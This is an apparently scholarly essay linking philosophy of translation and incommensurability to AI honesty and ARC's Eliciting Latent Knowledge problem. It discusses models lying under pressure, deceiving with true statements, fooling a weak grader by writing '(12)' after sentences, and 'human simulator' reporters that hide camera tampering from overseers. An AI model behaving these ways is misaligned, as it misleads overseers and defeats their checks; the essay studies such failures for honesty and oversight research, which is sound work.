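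The obvious reply is to use a list. A Copernican can say that the Moon, the Sun and five other named bodies travel around the Earth, and add that this is false of six of the seven. The same reply applies to Kuhn's other example, taken from the linguist John Lyons. French has *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette* but no single word for everything that English speakers call a mat. Kuhn infers that "The cat sat on the mat" has no exact French equivalent, but a French speaker could join the separate cases with "or". In the terms used for the vault camera, French splits the English cell, and the translation loss is zero.

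A term can therefore be untranslatable in Kuhn's sense even if all the information is kept. A list of its past applications can be complete and still give no guidance about new cases. It doesn't settle whether Ptolemy would have counted a body nobody had yet seen as a planet, whereas someone who had learned to use his word would have a view. Kuhn stresses in *Dubbing and Redubbing* that people learn such terms from examples together with laws, not from definitions, and the list can leave out what they learned.

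Wang (2002), in *Taxonomy, truth-value gaps and incommensurability*, thinks that Kuhn should not have relied on translation at all. He rebuilds Kuhn's position around *truth-value gaps*, which occur when a sentence that is true or false in one theory's language is neither in another's. He suggests that a Western doctor would not judge the sentence "an excess of *yin* causes a painful spleen" either true or false, because her medicine does not include the forces that the sentence presupposes.

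Wang's example from physics allows a comparison between this kind of gap and Field's. Newton assumed that all events have a single order in time, but in relativity they do not. Suppose two lamps 3,000 kilometres apart flash a thousandth of a second apart. Light covers only 300 kilometres in that time, so the order of the flashes depends on the observer's motion. An observer who travels from the earlier lamp towards the later one at more than a tenth of the speed of light will find the order reversed. For Wang, "The first lamp flashed before the second" has no truth value in relativity unless somebody specifies a frame of reference. Field's rule would make it indeterminate, which so far looks like the same result.

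But "Newton was born before Einstein" uses the same outdated notion of "before". A signal could easily have travelled from one birth to the other, so all observers agree on the order. Field's rule, with each frame as a possible reading, therefore makes the sentence true. If falsely presupposing absolute time is enough to leave a sentence without a truth value, this sentence has none. That seems too harsh, and the natural fix is to count the presupposition only where it affects the answer. Wang's account would then come close to Field's in cases like this one.

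The two approaches also treat contradictions differently. If a sentence P has no truth value, Wang holds that "P and not P" has none either, so someone who contradicts themselves in outdated terms is not asserting or denying anything. On Field's rule, they have still said something false, because "P and not P" is false on every reading. I think there is a place for both approaches, because Field's rule can be applied to "mass", which has corresponding modern quantities, but not to *yin*, which has none.

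### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

Even if lexicons can differ in this way, Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that the idea of a completely untranslatable language makes no sense. He treats a conceptual scheme as what intertranslatable languages share, so a completely different scheme would be "largely true but not translatable". He objects that nobody understands truth in a language apart from translation. To explain when the French sentence "La neige est blanche" is true, an English speaker says that it is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of the French. Without a translation, the speaker would have nothing to put after "if and only if".

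A chain of translations does not help show that a language could be untranslatable into English. Suppose English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but English speakers cannot translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how the English speakers know that the Saturnians are translating at all. They have only their own translation of what the Saturnians say about it, and the Saturnians' claim to translate Plutonian gives them a reason to doubt that translation.

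Davidson treats partial failure differently. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl", a similar boat with its rear mast further back. The friend may have misjudged the mast or may use the word differently. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, a different use of the word is the better explanation. Interpreters have to work out beliefs and meanings together, and they can start only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, which philosophers call the *principle of charity*. But Davidson holds that even after an interpreter has done this as well as possible, no principle or evidence can settle whether a difference is in beliefs or in concepts.

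Keeping the old words does not show that the concepts have stayed the same, either. Davidson imagines a minister who orders people to talk about bodily states instead of emotions. The new phrases might take over the role of the old ones, so the minister could not tell from the vocabulary whether anyone's concepts had changed.

Davidson observes that Kuhn describes old science in modern English, which suggests that translation was possible all along. Kuhn gives the good reply that the historian teaches readers some of the old language, and that learning a language does not guarantee the ability to translate it. A historian who learns Ptolemy's vocabulary becomes bilingual, and Kuhn warns that bilinguals must always remember which community they are talking to. He also rejects Davidson's idea of a scheme as something that could be largely true. For Kuhn, a scheme makes certain beliefs possible,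 and only the beliefs can be true or false.

Davidson also sets aside the possibility that translation works in only one direction, which matters for any change of theory. A modern chemist can explain what Priestley was handling when he spoke of dephlogisticated air, but Priestley had no words for "Oxygen has atomic number 8". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* describes a similar view in Kuhn's late work, that new statements are nonsensical in the older vocabulary and scientists can make them only after the new theory arrives.

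Kuhn and Davidson are closer on total failure of translation than their reputations suggest. Kuhn accepts that lexicons must overlap in major ways, since otherwise nobody could learn a new one, and Davidson accepts that translation can fail locally when most of it succeeds. Davidson's argument is convincing against a language that can't be translated at all. It is much less reassuring about a single word, because an interpreter can understand nearly everything a speaker says and still misinterpret "planet".

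### The verdicts compared

None of these philosophers discusses all three sentences below, so some entries apply an account to another author's example.

| Account | "Its momentum is its mass times its velocity", of a body at 0.6 of light speed | "Dephlogisticated air feeds a flame", said over a jar of oxygen | "That aeroplane is a bird", said by an islander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Indeterminate | True, if oxygen is the only candidate | Indeterminate before the first encounter |
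| Kitcher | True or false, depending on what fixed the reference of "mass" on that occasion | True | Depends on what fixed the reference of "bird" on that occasion |
| Wilson | Open until physicists extend the word to fast bodies | Depends on how chemists extended the term | True if the islanders first saw one in flight |
| Kuhn | A candidate for truth in Newton's lexicon, but not in Einstein's | A candidate in Priestley's lexicon, but not in the modern one | Open until the islanders revise their classification |
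| Davidson | A false belief or a different meaning, with nothing to force the choice | True, with the term translated as "oxygen" | True, if "bird" translates best as "flying thing" |

The jar of oxygen is the strongest evidence against Kuhn. Priestley's remark was useful and anyone could check it, so a theory on which it has no truth value today seems incomplete. Kuhn can reply that a modern chemist can make a different, true statement about the same jar. This preserves the observation but doesn't explain why Priestley's own words were such a good guide to it.

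To apply Field's rule, an interpreter needs to know how the speaker's community generally used the word, in enough detail to list the quantities that fit, but not what occasioned the remark. Kitcher's interpreter does need to know the occasion, so a transcript of Priestley's words would not be enough without some record of what prompted them. Wilson's case requires knowing the order in which the community met new things, including those it met after the speaker's death. Kuhn's interpreter has to learn the old vocabulary as a whole, with the examples and laws through which its users acquired it. Davidson's interpreter needs the widest evidence, namely which other sentences the speaker accepts and in what circumstances. Even then, two interpretations may fit equally well, one on which the speaker is mistaken and one on which the speaker means something else.

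## What an honest answer is when the question's terms no longer fit

A listener who can't tell whether a speaker holds an unusual belief or is using words in an unusual sense can't fully judge whether the speaker is honest. Most definitions of honesty for AI systems omit this difficulty because they assume that speaker and listener mean the same thing by a sentence.

### Where the definitions assume shared concepts

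*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if every statement it makes is true, and honest if it believes every statement it makes. A system that says nothing meets both definitions, so they are useful only if the system is also required to answer.

Both definitions use S for the words and also for the claim that the words make. When a storm cuts the power, the successor that applied "tampered" to any vault camera without a live view reports "Tampered". It means that the camera has no live view, which it believes and which is true. But the overseers take the report to mean that an intruder interfered, which is false. The successor is therefore honest and truthful if S is the claim it meant, but neither if S is the claim the overseers understood.

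The usual definition of lying has the same gap. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from the philosopher James Mahon, for whom a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the hearer to accept as true. The successor doesn't believe its report is false, so by this definition it isn't lying.

A speaker can also deceive with true words. If a model is asked why the power went out on a stormy night, and it knows that an intruder cut it, it might reply, "Storms often cause power cuts." Berger (2026) tested three open-source language models in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* and found that some reliably deceived without stating anything false. Evans and colleagues cover such cases with *broad truthfulness*, which requires a system to avoid misleading people and be open about the limits of its knowledge,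 as well as to avoid falsehoods. They base their proposed standard on the narrower aim of avoiding falsehoods because broad truthfulness is so hard to specify.

Under an ontology shift, the broad notion is more relevant. A successor misleads its overseers if it knows they use "tampered" differently but keeps using the word in its own way. But it can foresee the misunderstanding only if it at least partly understands their concept. If it doesn't understand the concept at all, the nearest fault is negligence. Evans and colleagues define a *negligent falsehood* as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Evaluators can apply that standard without knowing the system's beliefs or motives, and they could extend it by asking whether a successor could have foreseen how people would understand its answer.

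*Truthful AI* also describes a company whose spokesperson sincerely says something that other staff know is false. We might say the company lied even though the spokesperson didn't. A successor model could resemble this company if the part that answers questions about database access kept the old classification of accounts while the part that makes plans used the new estimates of who could recover what.

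A more recent formal paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), makes the assumption of shared concepts explicit. It describes an AI's environment as a diagram of variables that influence one another. A question names one variable in the diagram, and an answer gives that variable's value. This is a clear way to define honest answers when "tampered" is one of the variables, but it doesn't cover a question whose key term matches none of them.

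### ARC's test for a clear failure

In ARC's report, Christiano and colleagues deliberately set borderline cases aside. They count an answer as a clear failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows it is wrong.

On this account, a model understands a question well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms. An ontology shift doesn't necessarily prevent this. The function model from the vault example sorts cameras only by whether they run and give a live view, but it might still have learned from human writing that people say "tampered" when they hear that an intruder cut the power. For the neighbour's flickering sign, however, people may have no settled answer to predict. Wilson's islanders gave opposite answers about the aeroplane depending on how they first encountered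 one.

The requirement that an answer be unambiguously wrong excludes the sign too, along with the newer model's "No" in the database example. That model may know exactly which records the outside firm pieced together, but it is unclear whether piecing them together counts as "access". The staff would do better to ask something concrete, such as whether any outside firm holds a copy of most of the records, because a "No" to that question would be a clear failure.

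Christiano and colleagues think a model most likely knows that its answer is wrong when it denies that an event happened but correctly predicts the event's visible consequences. The function model predicts a dead screen whether an intruder or a storm has cut the power, so its predictions give no sign that it knows which did. If it answers "No" after an intruder has cut the power, its answer is plainly wrong. The model understands the question but doesn't know that its answer is wrong, so ARC's test finds no clear failure. Yet the model had no more reason to believe its answer than to doubt it. *Truthful AI* defines an honest system as one that states only what it believes, so the answer is dishonest by that definition.

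ARC's narrow focus suits its purpose, which is to rule out bad training methods one at a time. Christiano and colleagues say a method with no clear failures would already be a promising step. But a model trained with such a method could still give confident answers to questions that its own concepts leave open.

### Five answers about a dead camera

Suppose the vault camera loses power on a stormy night. The function model places it in the "not running" cell, which contains two of the eight states, one in which an intruder has cut the power (state 4) and one in which a storm has (state 5). The staff ask, "Has anyone tampered with the camera?"

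The model could give the answer the staff would reach from the evidence they can see. They hear thunder and would blame the storm, so it answers "No". This answer is easy to produce and the staff will find it plausible, but it adds nothing to what they already think, and it hides the fact that the model can't tell. An intruder who knew the model answered this way could avoid detection by waiting for bad weather.

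The function model could instead say what the staff would conclude if they knew all the facts. That would be "Yes" in state 4 and "No" in state 5, which are the answers the staff want. But the function model's state doesn't contain this information, so someone would have to inspect the cable. Evans and colleagues suggest that a user can request this kind of answer with a follow-up question, such as whether the user would significantly change their mind after researching the topic for a day. They call this *truthfulness amplification*. The function model's truthful reply would be "Possibly", which might prompt someone to check the cable. The method works less well for the flickering sign, because two people who learned the same facts in a different order might reach different verdicts.

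A third policy is to answer using the best reading of the old term that the model's concepts allow. Two readings tie here, because each agrees with the staff's concept in seven of the eight states. "Running, but with no live view" covers states 1 to 3, and "no live view" covers states 1 to 5. They differ only when the camera isn't running. Field's rule for terms with several readings would make the answer indeterminate, although the staff's own concept gives a definite one. Staff who fear burglars more than false alarms would prefer the second reading, which makes the answer "Yes". But they couldn't tell from "Yes" alone that the model chose between readings, or that it would have given the same answer after a storm.

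The model might also reply, "The question does not apply, because I classify cameras by whether they work." The explanation is true, but the first half is misleading, because either an intruder cut the power or nobody did, and the staff understand the difference. The reply presents a gap in the model's knowledge as a fault in the question. It would be a better response to the flickering sign, where the old concept may give no answer. If overseers accept this reply too readily, they will also give the model a way to evade any question.

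Finally, the model could explain its distinction to the staff before it answers: "I put all cameras that aren't running into one group. An intruder or a storm could have cut the power, and I can't tell which." This option conceals the least and tells the staff what to check. But it takes up their time, and it is useless to an automated monitor that accepts only "Yes" or "No". The explanation may also change the staff's own concept if they get used to asking whether cameras work and stop asking who broke them. Evans and colleagues foresee a related problem, that people may start to ignore caveats if every statement carries one. They expect users to prefer systems that use caveats sparingly.

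For the dead camera, the second sentence of that explanation is enough. The staff already have the concepts of an intruder and a storm, so they can act on "I can't tell which" without learning how the model groups cameras. In the database case, however, the newer model has information that the staff have no word for. A longer explanation is worth their time there, because any one-word answer would leave out what they most need to know.

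### How an honesty benchmark would score them

MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, separates honesty from accuracy by first finding out what a model believes. It has 1,500 examples, each about a verifiable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The testers ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, the testers treat them as the model's belief. They then give the model a reason to say something else. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of scenario, including one that tests whether a model doubles down on a falsehood it has already produced.

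A second language model identifies the answer each response commits to. If the answer under pressure differs from the belief, the testers record a lie. They count evasive answers and inconsistent beliefs separately, and neither lowers the honesty score, which is one minus the share of lies.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and list lie rates for ten of them, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). All of these models are now old, so the rates may be a poor guide to current ones. The scoring method seems sound for its purpose, since it agreed with human labels in 86.4% of 150 checked cases. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched their verdicts 83.6% of the time.

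The table applies this method to the five answers in the case where an intruder did cut the power and the model follows the same policy with and without pressure.

| Policy | Answer | Verdict by MASK's method |
|---|---|---|
| What the staff would conclude from the visible evidence | "No" | Honest but inaccurate |
| What the staff would conclude from all the facts | "Yes", after an inspection | Honest and accurate |
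| Best reading of the old term, taken as "no live view" | "Yes" | Honest and accurate |
| Rejecting the question | "The question does not apply" | No belief, so no lie |
| Teaching the distinction first | "I can't tell which" | No belief, so no lie |

All five answers get the full honesty score, so a careful explanation scores no higher than a refusal. The method compares one answer with another in the same vocabulary, so a model that consistently misuses a word will always appear honest. The first answer counts as inaccurate only if the testers know about the intruder.

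Testers who compare a model's answers to neutral and pressured questions could also find a lie where there was none. Suppose a successor model uses "tampered" to mean "running, but with no live view" when a technician asks about a camera's condition, but only "no live view" when a manager wants a report for the insurers. Asked whether a dead camera was tampered, it would tell the technician no and the manager yes, and each answer would be true as the model meant it. If the technician's question was neutral and the manager's was pressured, the testers would record a lie.

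Ren and colleagues avoid subjective and widely debated questions, so they don't claim to cover such cases. A high score isn't evidence that the model and its overseers share concepts.

A newer testbed comes closer to checking beliefs independently of a model's answers. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 reasoning models with hidden beliefs, then verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning and checked that they carried over to new tasks. Of four lie detectors, only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well on these models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest statements, was 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Cooney attributes part of this result to the verification, which favoured beliefs that a reader could find in the reasoning. The verification would probably also have excluded any belief framed in concepts that no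 reader had. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's work on *confessions* gives a model more room to explain itself. After its main answer, the model writes a second report, which a judge rewards only for honesty. Admitting to bad behaviour doesn't reduce the reward the model earned for its main answer.

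*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this should work even when a model can fool the judge. On a hard programming task, a model might have a 10% chance of writing a correct program and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it does better by cheating. If it then denied cheating, it might fool the confession judge half the time. But a model that cheated can easily show how it did so, and the judge can easily check. As long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, the model gets more reward on average by confessing than by denying.

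In one experiment, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was a weaker model that counted badly, and the model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" after sentences of a different length. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting these failures. The same judge graded the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

A confession lists what a good answer should have achieved and whether the answer achieved it. Unlike a bare "Yes" or "No", it also has a field for uncertainties, ambiguities and judgement calls. The function model could write there that it can't distinguish an intruder from a storm, and the newer database model could write that "access" might or might not cover what the outside firm did.

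Barak and colleagues evaluate confessions in a way that is less favourable to such remarks. When a model has misbehaved, they count a confession as good only if it names an objective that the model failed because of the misbehaviour. They put a confession in a different category if it mentions the behaviour only under "uncertainties" or expresses doubt about whether it took place. Training made the confessions more definite in this sense, which is an improvement when a model has cheated on a word count. But when the doubt is about whether an old word covers a new case, a definite confession may be less honest than an uncertain one.

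Barak and colleagues also report that models are more likely to fail to confess when the original fault came from confusion than when it was deliberate. A successor that misapplies an old concept seems closer to confusion. Whoever judges a confession also needs to be able to check it. Anyone can count twelve words once a confession points to the sentence, and the security staff could test a claim about the chatbot by trying to recover some records themselves. A claim that rests on a distinction with no such visible effect would be much harder to verify. Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might confess honestly about what people ask but not about what they didn't know to ask.

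### Whether models have beliefs to report

If language models have no beliefs, their answers cannot be honest or dishonest in the sense used so far. In 2021, Evans and colleagues thought it unclear what beliefs, if any, to ascribe to a model such as GPT-3, which is one reason they preferred truthfulness as a standard.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two existing methods for measuring a model's beliefs and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. They argue that the methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if models do have beliefs. But in an online summary of the work, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, they call the arguments that language models *cannot* have beliefs misguided. They regard whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question, because a system often has to track the truth to achieve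 its other goals. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise reject the arguments that language models can't represent the world because they are trained only to predict the next word, or because they rely on memorisation and shallow shortcuts.

A common reply to the sceptics is to use a less demanding definition of belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having one. It warns that this is harder with language models than with people or animals, because the models' beliefs change easily with the context and the models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A question in outdated terms might have the same effect. If the staff ask about "tampering", the successor model might answer as a security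 guard would have answered when its predecessor was in use, and the staff would learn about the guard's beliefs instead of the model's.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, directly tested the predictive account. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. For every case they used 16 prompts, some of which asked for a probability, some for a decision, and some of which offered a bet. They checked whether a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, could account for all the responses.

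For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that

logit Pr(yes) = a + b × logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The term a reflects how readily the model says yes to that prompt, and b reflects how sharply its choice depends on its belief. If a is 0 and b is 3, a belief of 0.6 gives a 77% chance of "yes" and a belief of 0.8 gives 98%. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Replacing z with a pair of numbers did not detectably improve the predictions.

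This is good evidence that describing capable models as having beliefs is useful. It also suggests a better test for the dead camera case than asking a single question. Suppose the function model answers a yes-or-no question with a flat "No" but gives a 50% chance of an intruder when asked for a probability. Both responses can fit a belief of z = 0.5, because a differs between prompts. If a is −3 for the yes-or-no question, a belief of 0.5 gives only a 5% chance of "yes". The overseers would then know not to read the "No" as a confident belief that nobody had interfered. The test wouldn't expose a model that always answers as the staff would, because that model would also bet as they would, and one number could describe all of that behaviour.

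In all three areas, people had also defined the unknown in advance, and it always had an answer. The function model can't determine who cut the power. Another model might have every fact about the neighbour's flickering sign, but the meaning of "tampered" could still leave open whether the word applies. Both models could give a z of about 0.5, although an inspection would help only the first.

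## Why a model trained to answer questions may learn the wrong translation

A model can pass every test its overseers know how to score by always answering as they would. Such a model could result, without anyone intending it, from the obvious way to train for honesty, which is to reward correct answers wherever people know them. Christiano and colleagues built their report around this danger. They call the problem of getting a model to report what it knows about events its overseers can't see *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of that work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

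### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with machinery so complicated that only an AI can operate it. The AI's main part is a *predictor*, which takes the first part of a video from the vault's camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. A search program tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video also looks good if a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it over the lens. The predictor has to represent the photograph somehow to predict that video for the right reason.

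The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to label confidently, and hope it will also answer correctly when people can't tell.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the humans both reason with a *Bayes net*, a set of variables linked by probabilities. For example, a thief's entry raises the chance that the diamond is taken, which raises the chance that the camera shows an empty pedestal. They want the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which computes the human variables from the predictor's variables. They fear it will instead be a *human simulator*, which takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

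| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and covers the lens with a photograph | The diamond | None, because people can't be sure | "No" | "Yes" |

Both reporters get every labelled case right, so they get the same training score. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies those mistakes.

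Grading answers against the truth would distinguish the two reporters. Friedl and colleagues prove that sufficiently capable agents with enough information are honest exactly when they are truthful, so correct grading can reward honesty. But the two reporters give different answers only in cases where nobody knows the right answer to grade against.

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it produces a bad reporter. One such situation defeats the method, even if it is unlikely, as long as it is coherent. They set this standard because a method that works on today's models might fail soon after models surpass people, leaving no time to develop another. A method that loses the game may still work in practice.

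### Proposals for better labels

The first proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault and label what happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, and an observer who checks only three others notices nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong. But a better simulator would check all hundred, as an ideally thorough person would, and match the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. This simulator and the direct translator would differ only if the AI exploited something outside human concepts, such as an unknown property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory, and no operator could provide an example of that.

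People could instead use AI assistants to speed up science until they understood transistors too. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest. Their counterexample is that this science could take far more computation than training the predictor, because training can find any variables that predict the video, while science has to find ones that people can understand. For example, training a network to explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation than training one only to predict the shape. With a practical limit on computation, the reporter could simulate people who had learned everything science could discover within that limit, and it would still miss tampering that only the predictor understood.

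A third proposal, *imitative generalization*, searches for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions of the video. People would then adopt the changed model and use it to label harder cases. This works if the new model adds the concept of a transistor and keeps the concepts "diamond" and "robber". But the search selects only for prediction, and the model that predicts best may drop "diamond" altogether. People who adopted that model could predict the video but still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the vault.

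Here the overseers' own ontology shifts. They might still study the new model and work out how it relates to the old concepts. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains us, where the right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it. But they want a procedure for recognising the right correspondence in any model, and they don't have one.

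Adding sensors has a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers hiding a second set of sensors from the predictor and showing their readings to human labelers. A simulator could guess where the hidden sensors were, predict their readings and answer as a person with all the readings would.

The overseers could also look for an experiment that exposes tampering, and distrust the vault if a short one exists. In the Center's example, tampering that takes an AI 10N + 100 steps can be exposed in N steps. Exposing 200 steps of tampering would therefore take only 10 steps, but exposing 3,100 would take 300. An "experiment" could produce equally alarming evidence about an innocent vault in 200 steps by tampering with it, so the innocent vault would look less safe than the one with 3,100 steps of tampering.

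### Penalties on the human simulator

Better labels don't rule out a human simulator, so Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing features that it should have and a direct translator should lack.

Penalizing complexity is an obvious way to favor a direct translator over a human simulator, but it works only if the translator's dictionary is shorter than the simulator's model of human reasoning. As in the Game of Life example, the dictionary can grow until it is longer. If human reasoning takes 10 million bits to describe and the dictionary takes 100 bits for each of the predictor's variables, direct translation is simpler only for predictors with fewer than 100,000 variables.

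A penalty on computation time does better at favoring the direct translator. A human simulator has to draw conclusions from the video, while a direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out, and this advantage may grow as predictors improve. The penalty fails if the training cases need only easy reasoning, because the simulator's computation time then stays fixed while the translator's rises as predictors improve. Harder cases help only if the direct translator can solve them, and both reporters might fail on an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a dataset of suitable difficulty exists, so they left this approach open.

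*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalizing reporters that use the later stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor usually computes that a thief has taken the diamond before it computes what the camera will show, so a direct translator can stop early. But a thief might first tamper with the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. In that case, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether it is. A reporter that stops once either result is available will answer "Yes" before the predictor has computed whether the diamond is safe.

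Another penalty discourages inconsistent answers across cases. If two break-ins are nearly identical but only one leaves a visible trace, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one looks suspicious. A bad reporter could avoid the penalty by making its answers pass every consistency check that people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth. They are less sure that it would always take less computation than honesty, and they call this part of their argument "very far from watertight". A consistency check combined with a time penalty was therefore among the more hopeful ideas in their report. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that the worst case has any solution at perhaps 50%.

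In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. According to *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. ARC gave prizes to entries that overcame every counterexample published by then, and then described new counterexamples to them. One of these entries is especially relevant to successive models. It proposes training a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, with a reporter for each, and penalizing the complexity of the change from one reporter to the next instead of each reporter's total complexity. The first predictor is simple enough that direct translation may be the easiest way to answer. After that, updating an honest reporter should require a smaller change than replacing it with a simulator.

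In the counterexample, the ontology shifts abruptly even though the predictor improves gradually. Suppose the seventh predictor adds a second way of predicting, as different from the first as objects are from squares in the Game of Life, and gives it 1% of the weight. Its forecasts barely change, but an honest reporter now needs a second dictionary. If that dictionary is longer than a human simulator, the smallest update keeps the old dictionary for the old part and simulates people for the new part. If later predictors rely more and more on the new part, their reporters will simulate people more and more often.

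The counterexample depends on the second dictionary being so long, and nobody has shown this is true of real models. But a small change in performance doesn't guarantee a small change in concepts.

### When the predecessor supplies the labels

The people who label can be replaced by the predecessor. What follows is an inference from ARC's argument, applied to the customer database.

1. The developers want the successor to answer "Does anyone outside the company have access to the customer database?" They run the predecessor on 10,000 past cases and use its answers as labels, which is far cheaper than asking the staff.
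2. The predecessor decides each case from accounts and permissions. Suppose it is right in 9,980 cases and wrong in 20, where an outsider was using an employee's stolen password.
3. Training might produce a direct translator, which converts the successor's estimates of who could recover what into the staff's concept of access. It matches 9,980 labels.
4. Training might also produce a *predecessor simulator*, which reconstructs the list of accounts and works out what the predecessor would have concluded. It matches all 10,000, so it gets the better score.
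5. After release, another outsider steals a password. The successor represents that this person can recover every record, but its reporter answers "No". The developers compare this with the predecessor's answer, find that the two agree, and count it as a pass.

Removing the 20 wrong labels would only restore the tie. The danger may also be greater than with human labels, because a fine-tuned successor may already contain much of what it needs to simulate the predecessor, and distillation directly rewards doing so.

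Other differences favour the overseers. Neighbouring generations may share most of their concepts, which would leave fewer to translate. Developers can also rerun the predecessor, read its activations and hide information from it. They could stage break-ins with stolen passwords and label those cases using their knowledge of what they did. As with the human operator, these cases would cover only the kinds of intrusion that somebody thinks to stage.

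*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a simple linear "ontology translation", in which a human concept is a weighted sum of the features in the model's ontology. It shows that the ambiguity vanishes in this case if the examples that people understand and label vary enough in those features.

Suppose the successor has a feature r, which is 1 if an outsider can recover the records and 0 otherwise, and a feature a, which is 1 if an outsider holds an account and 0 otherwise. The reporter computes w₁r + w₂a. If r and a are equal in every labelled case, any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Weights of 1 and 0 give the direct translator, and weights of 0 and 1 give the predecessor simulator. One correctly labelled case of a stolen password, with r = 1, a = 0 and the answer 1, forces w₁ to be 1 and w₂ to be 0. A real network might have thousands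 of features, and its labelled cases would have to vary in as many independent ways to determine all the weights. The result also assumes that a linear translation exists, so it doesn't cover ARC's worst case.

Developers who know the predecessor makes mistakes might try to extrapolate beyond it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on a range of oversight quality, then tries to draw out the model's knowledge of what an "ideal" evaluator would accept. The Alignment Research Center considered a similar plan in 2022, using labels from a series of better and better overseers. It objected that the model might learn to imitate an overseer only somewhat better than any in training, who could still miss some tampering. If each label carried a number for the overseer's quality, the model might also treat an unfamiliar number as a sign of an accident. The same objection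 would apply to labels from a series of predecessors.

### Whether too many translations fit

So far the bad reporter has ignored most of the predictor's state, but philosophers have a deeper worry that applies even to a reporter that connects every word to something inside the network. W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "attached part of a rabbit", and pointing can't settle which, because the two always appear together. Hilary Putnam showed more generally that if one interpretation makes a set of sentences true, we can shuffle the objects that the words stand for, adjust the meanings of the predicates to compensate, and keep every sentence true.

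Suppose a predictor has variables for a diamond, a camera and a door, in that order. A shuffled dictionary connects "diamond" to the camera's variable, "camera" to the door's and "door" to the diamond's. It also interprets "is inside the vault" as "comes immediately after something inside the vault", counting the diamond as coming after the door. "The diamond is inside the vault" then refers to the camera's variable, but it is still true exactly when the diamond is inside, because the two changes cancel in every possible case, including a theft. This kind of shuffle doesn't harm overseers who want correct answers, though Putnam's argument may be a serious problem for theories of meaning.

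Calling an answer "true of the network" means little if the dictionary that translates the network's numbers into sentences can change from case to case. A reporter could first predict what its human teacher would say, then search for a reading of the numbers that makes that answer true. Because there are millions of numbers and only a few sentences, such a reading will nearly always exist. The reporter would still be a human simulator, since its answers come from predicting what the teacher would say.

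Requiring one short dictionary for every case rules this out, but it brings back the problem that the correct dictionary may be long. The philosopher David Lewis replied to Putnam that words refer to the more natural of the candidates that fit. That would help here if the same distinctions were natural for networks and for people, which is an empirical question.

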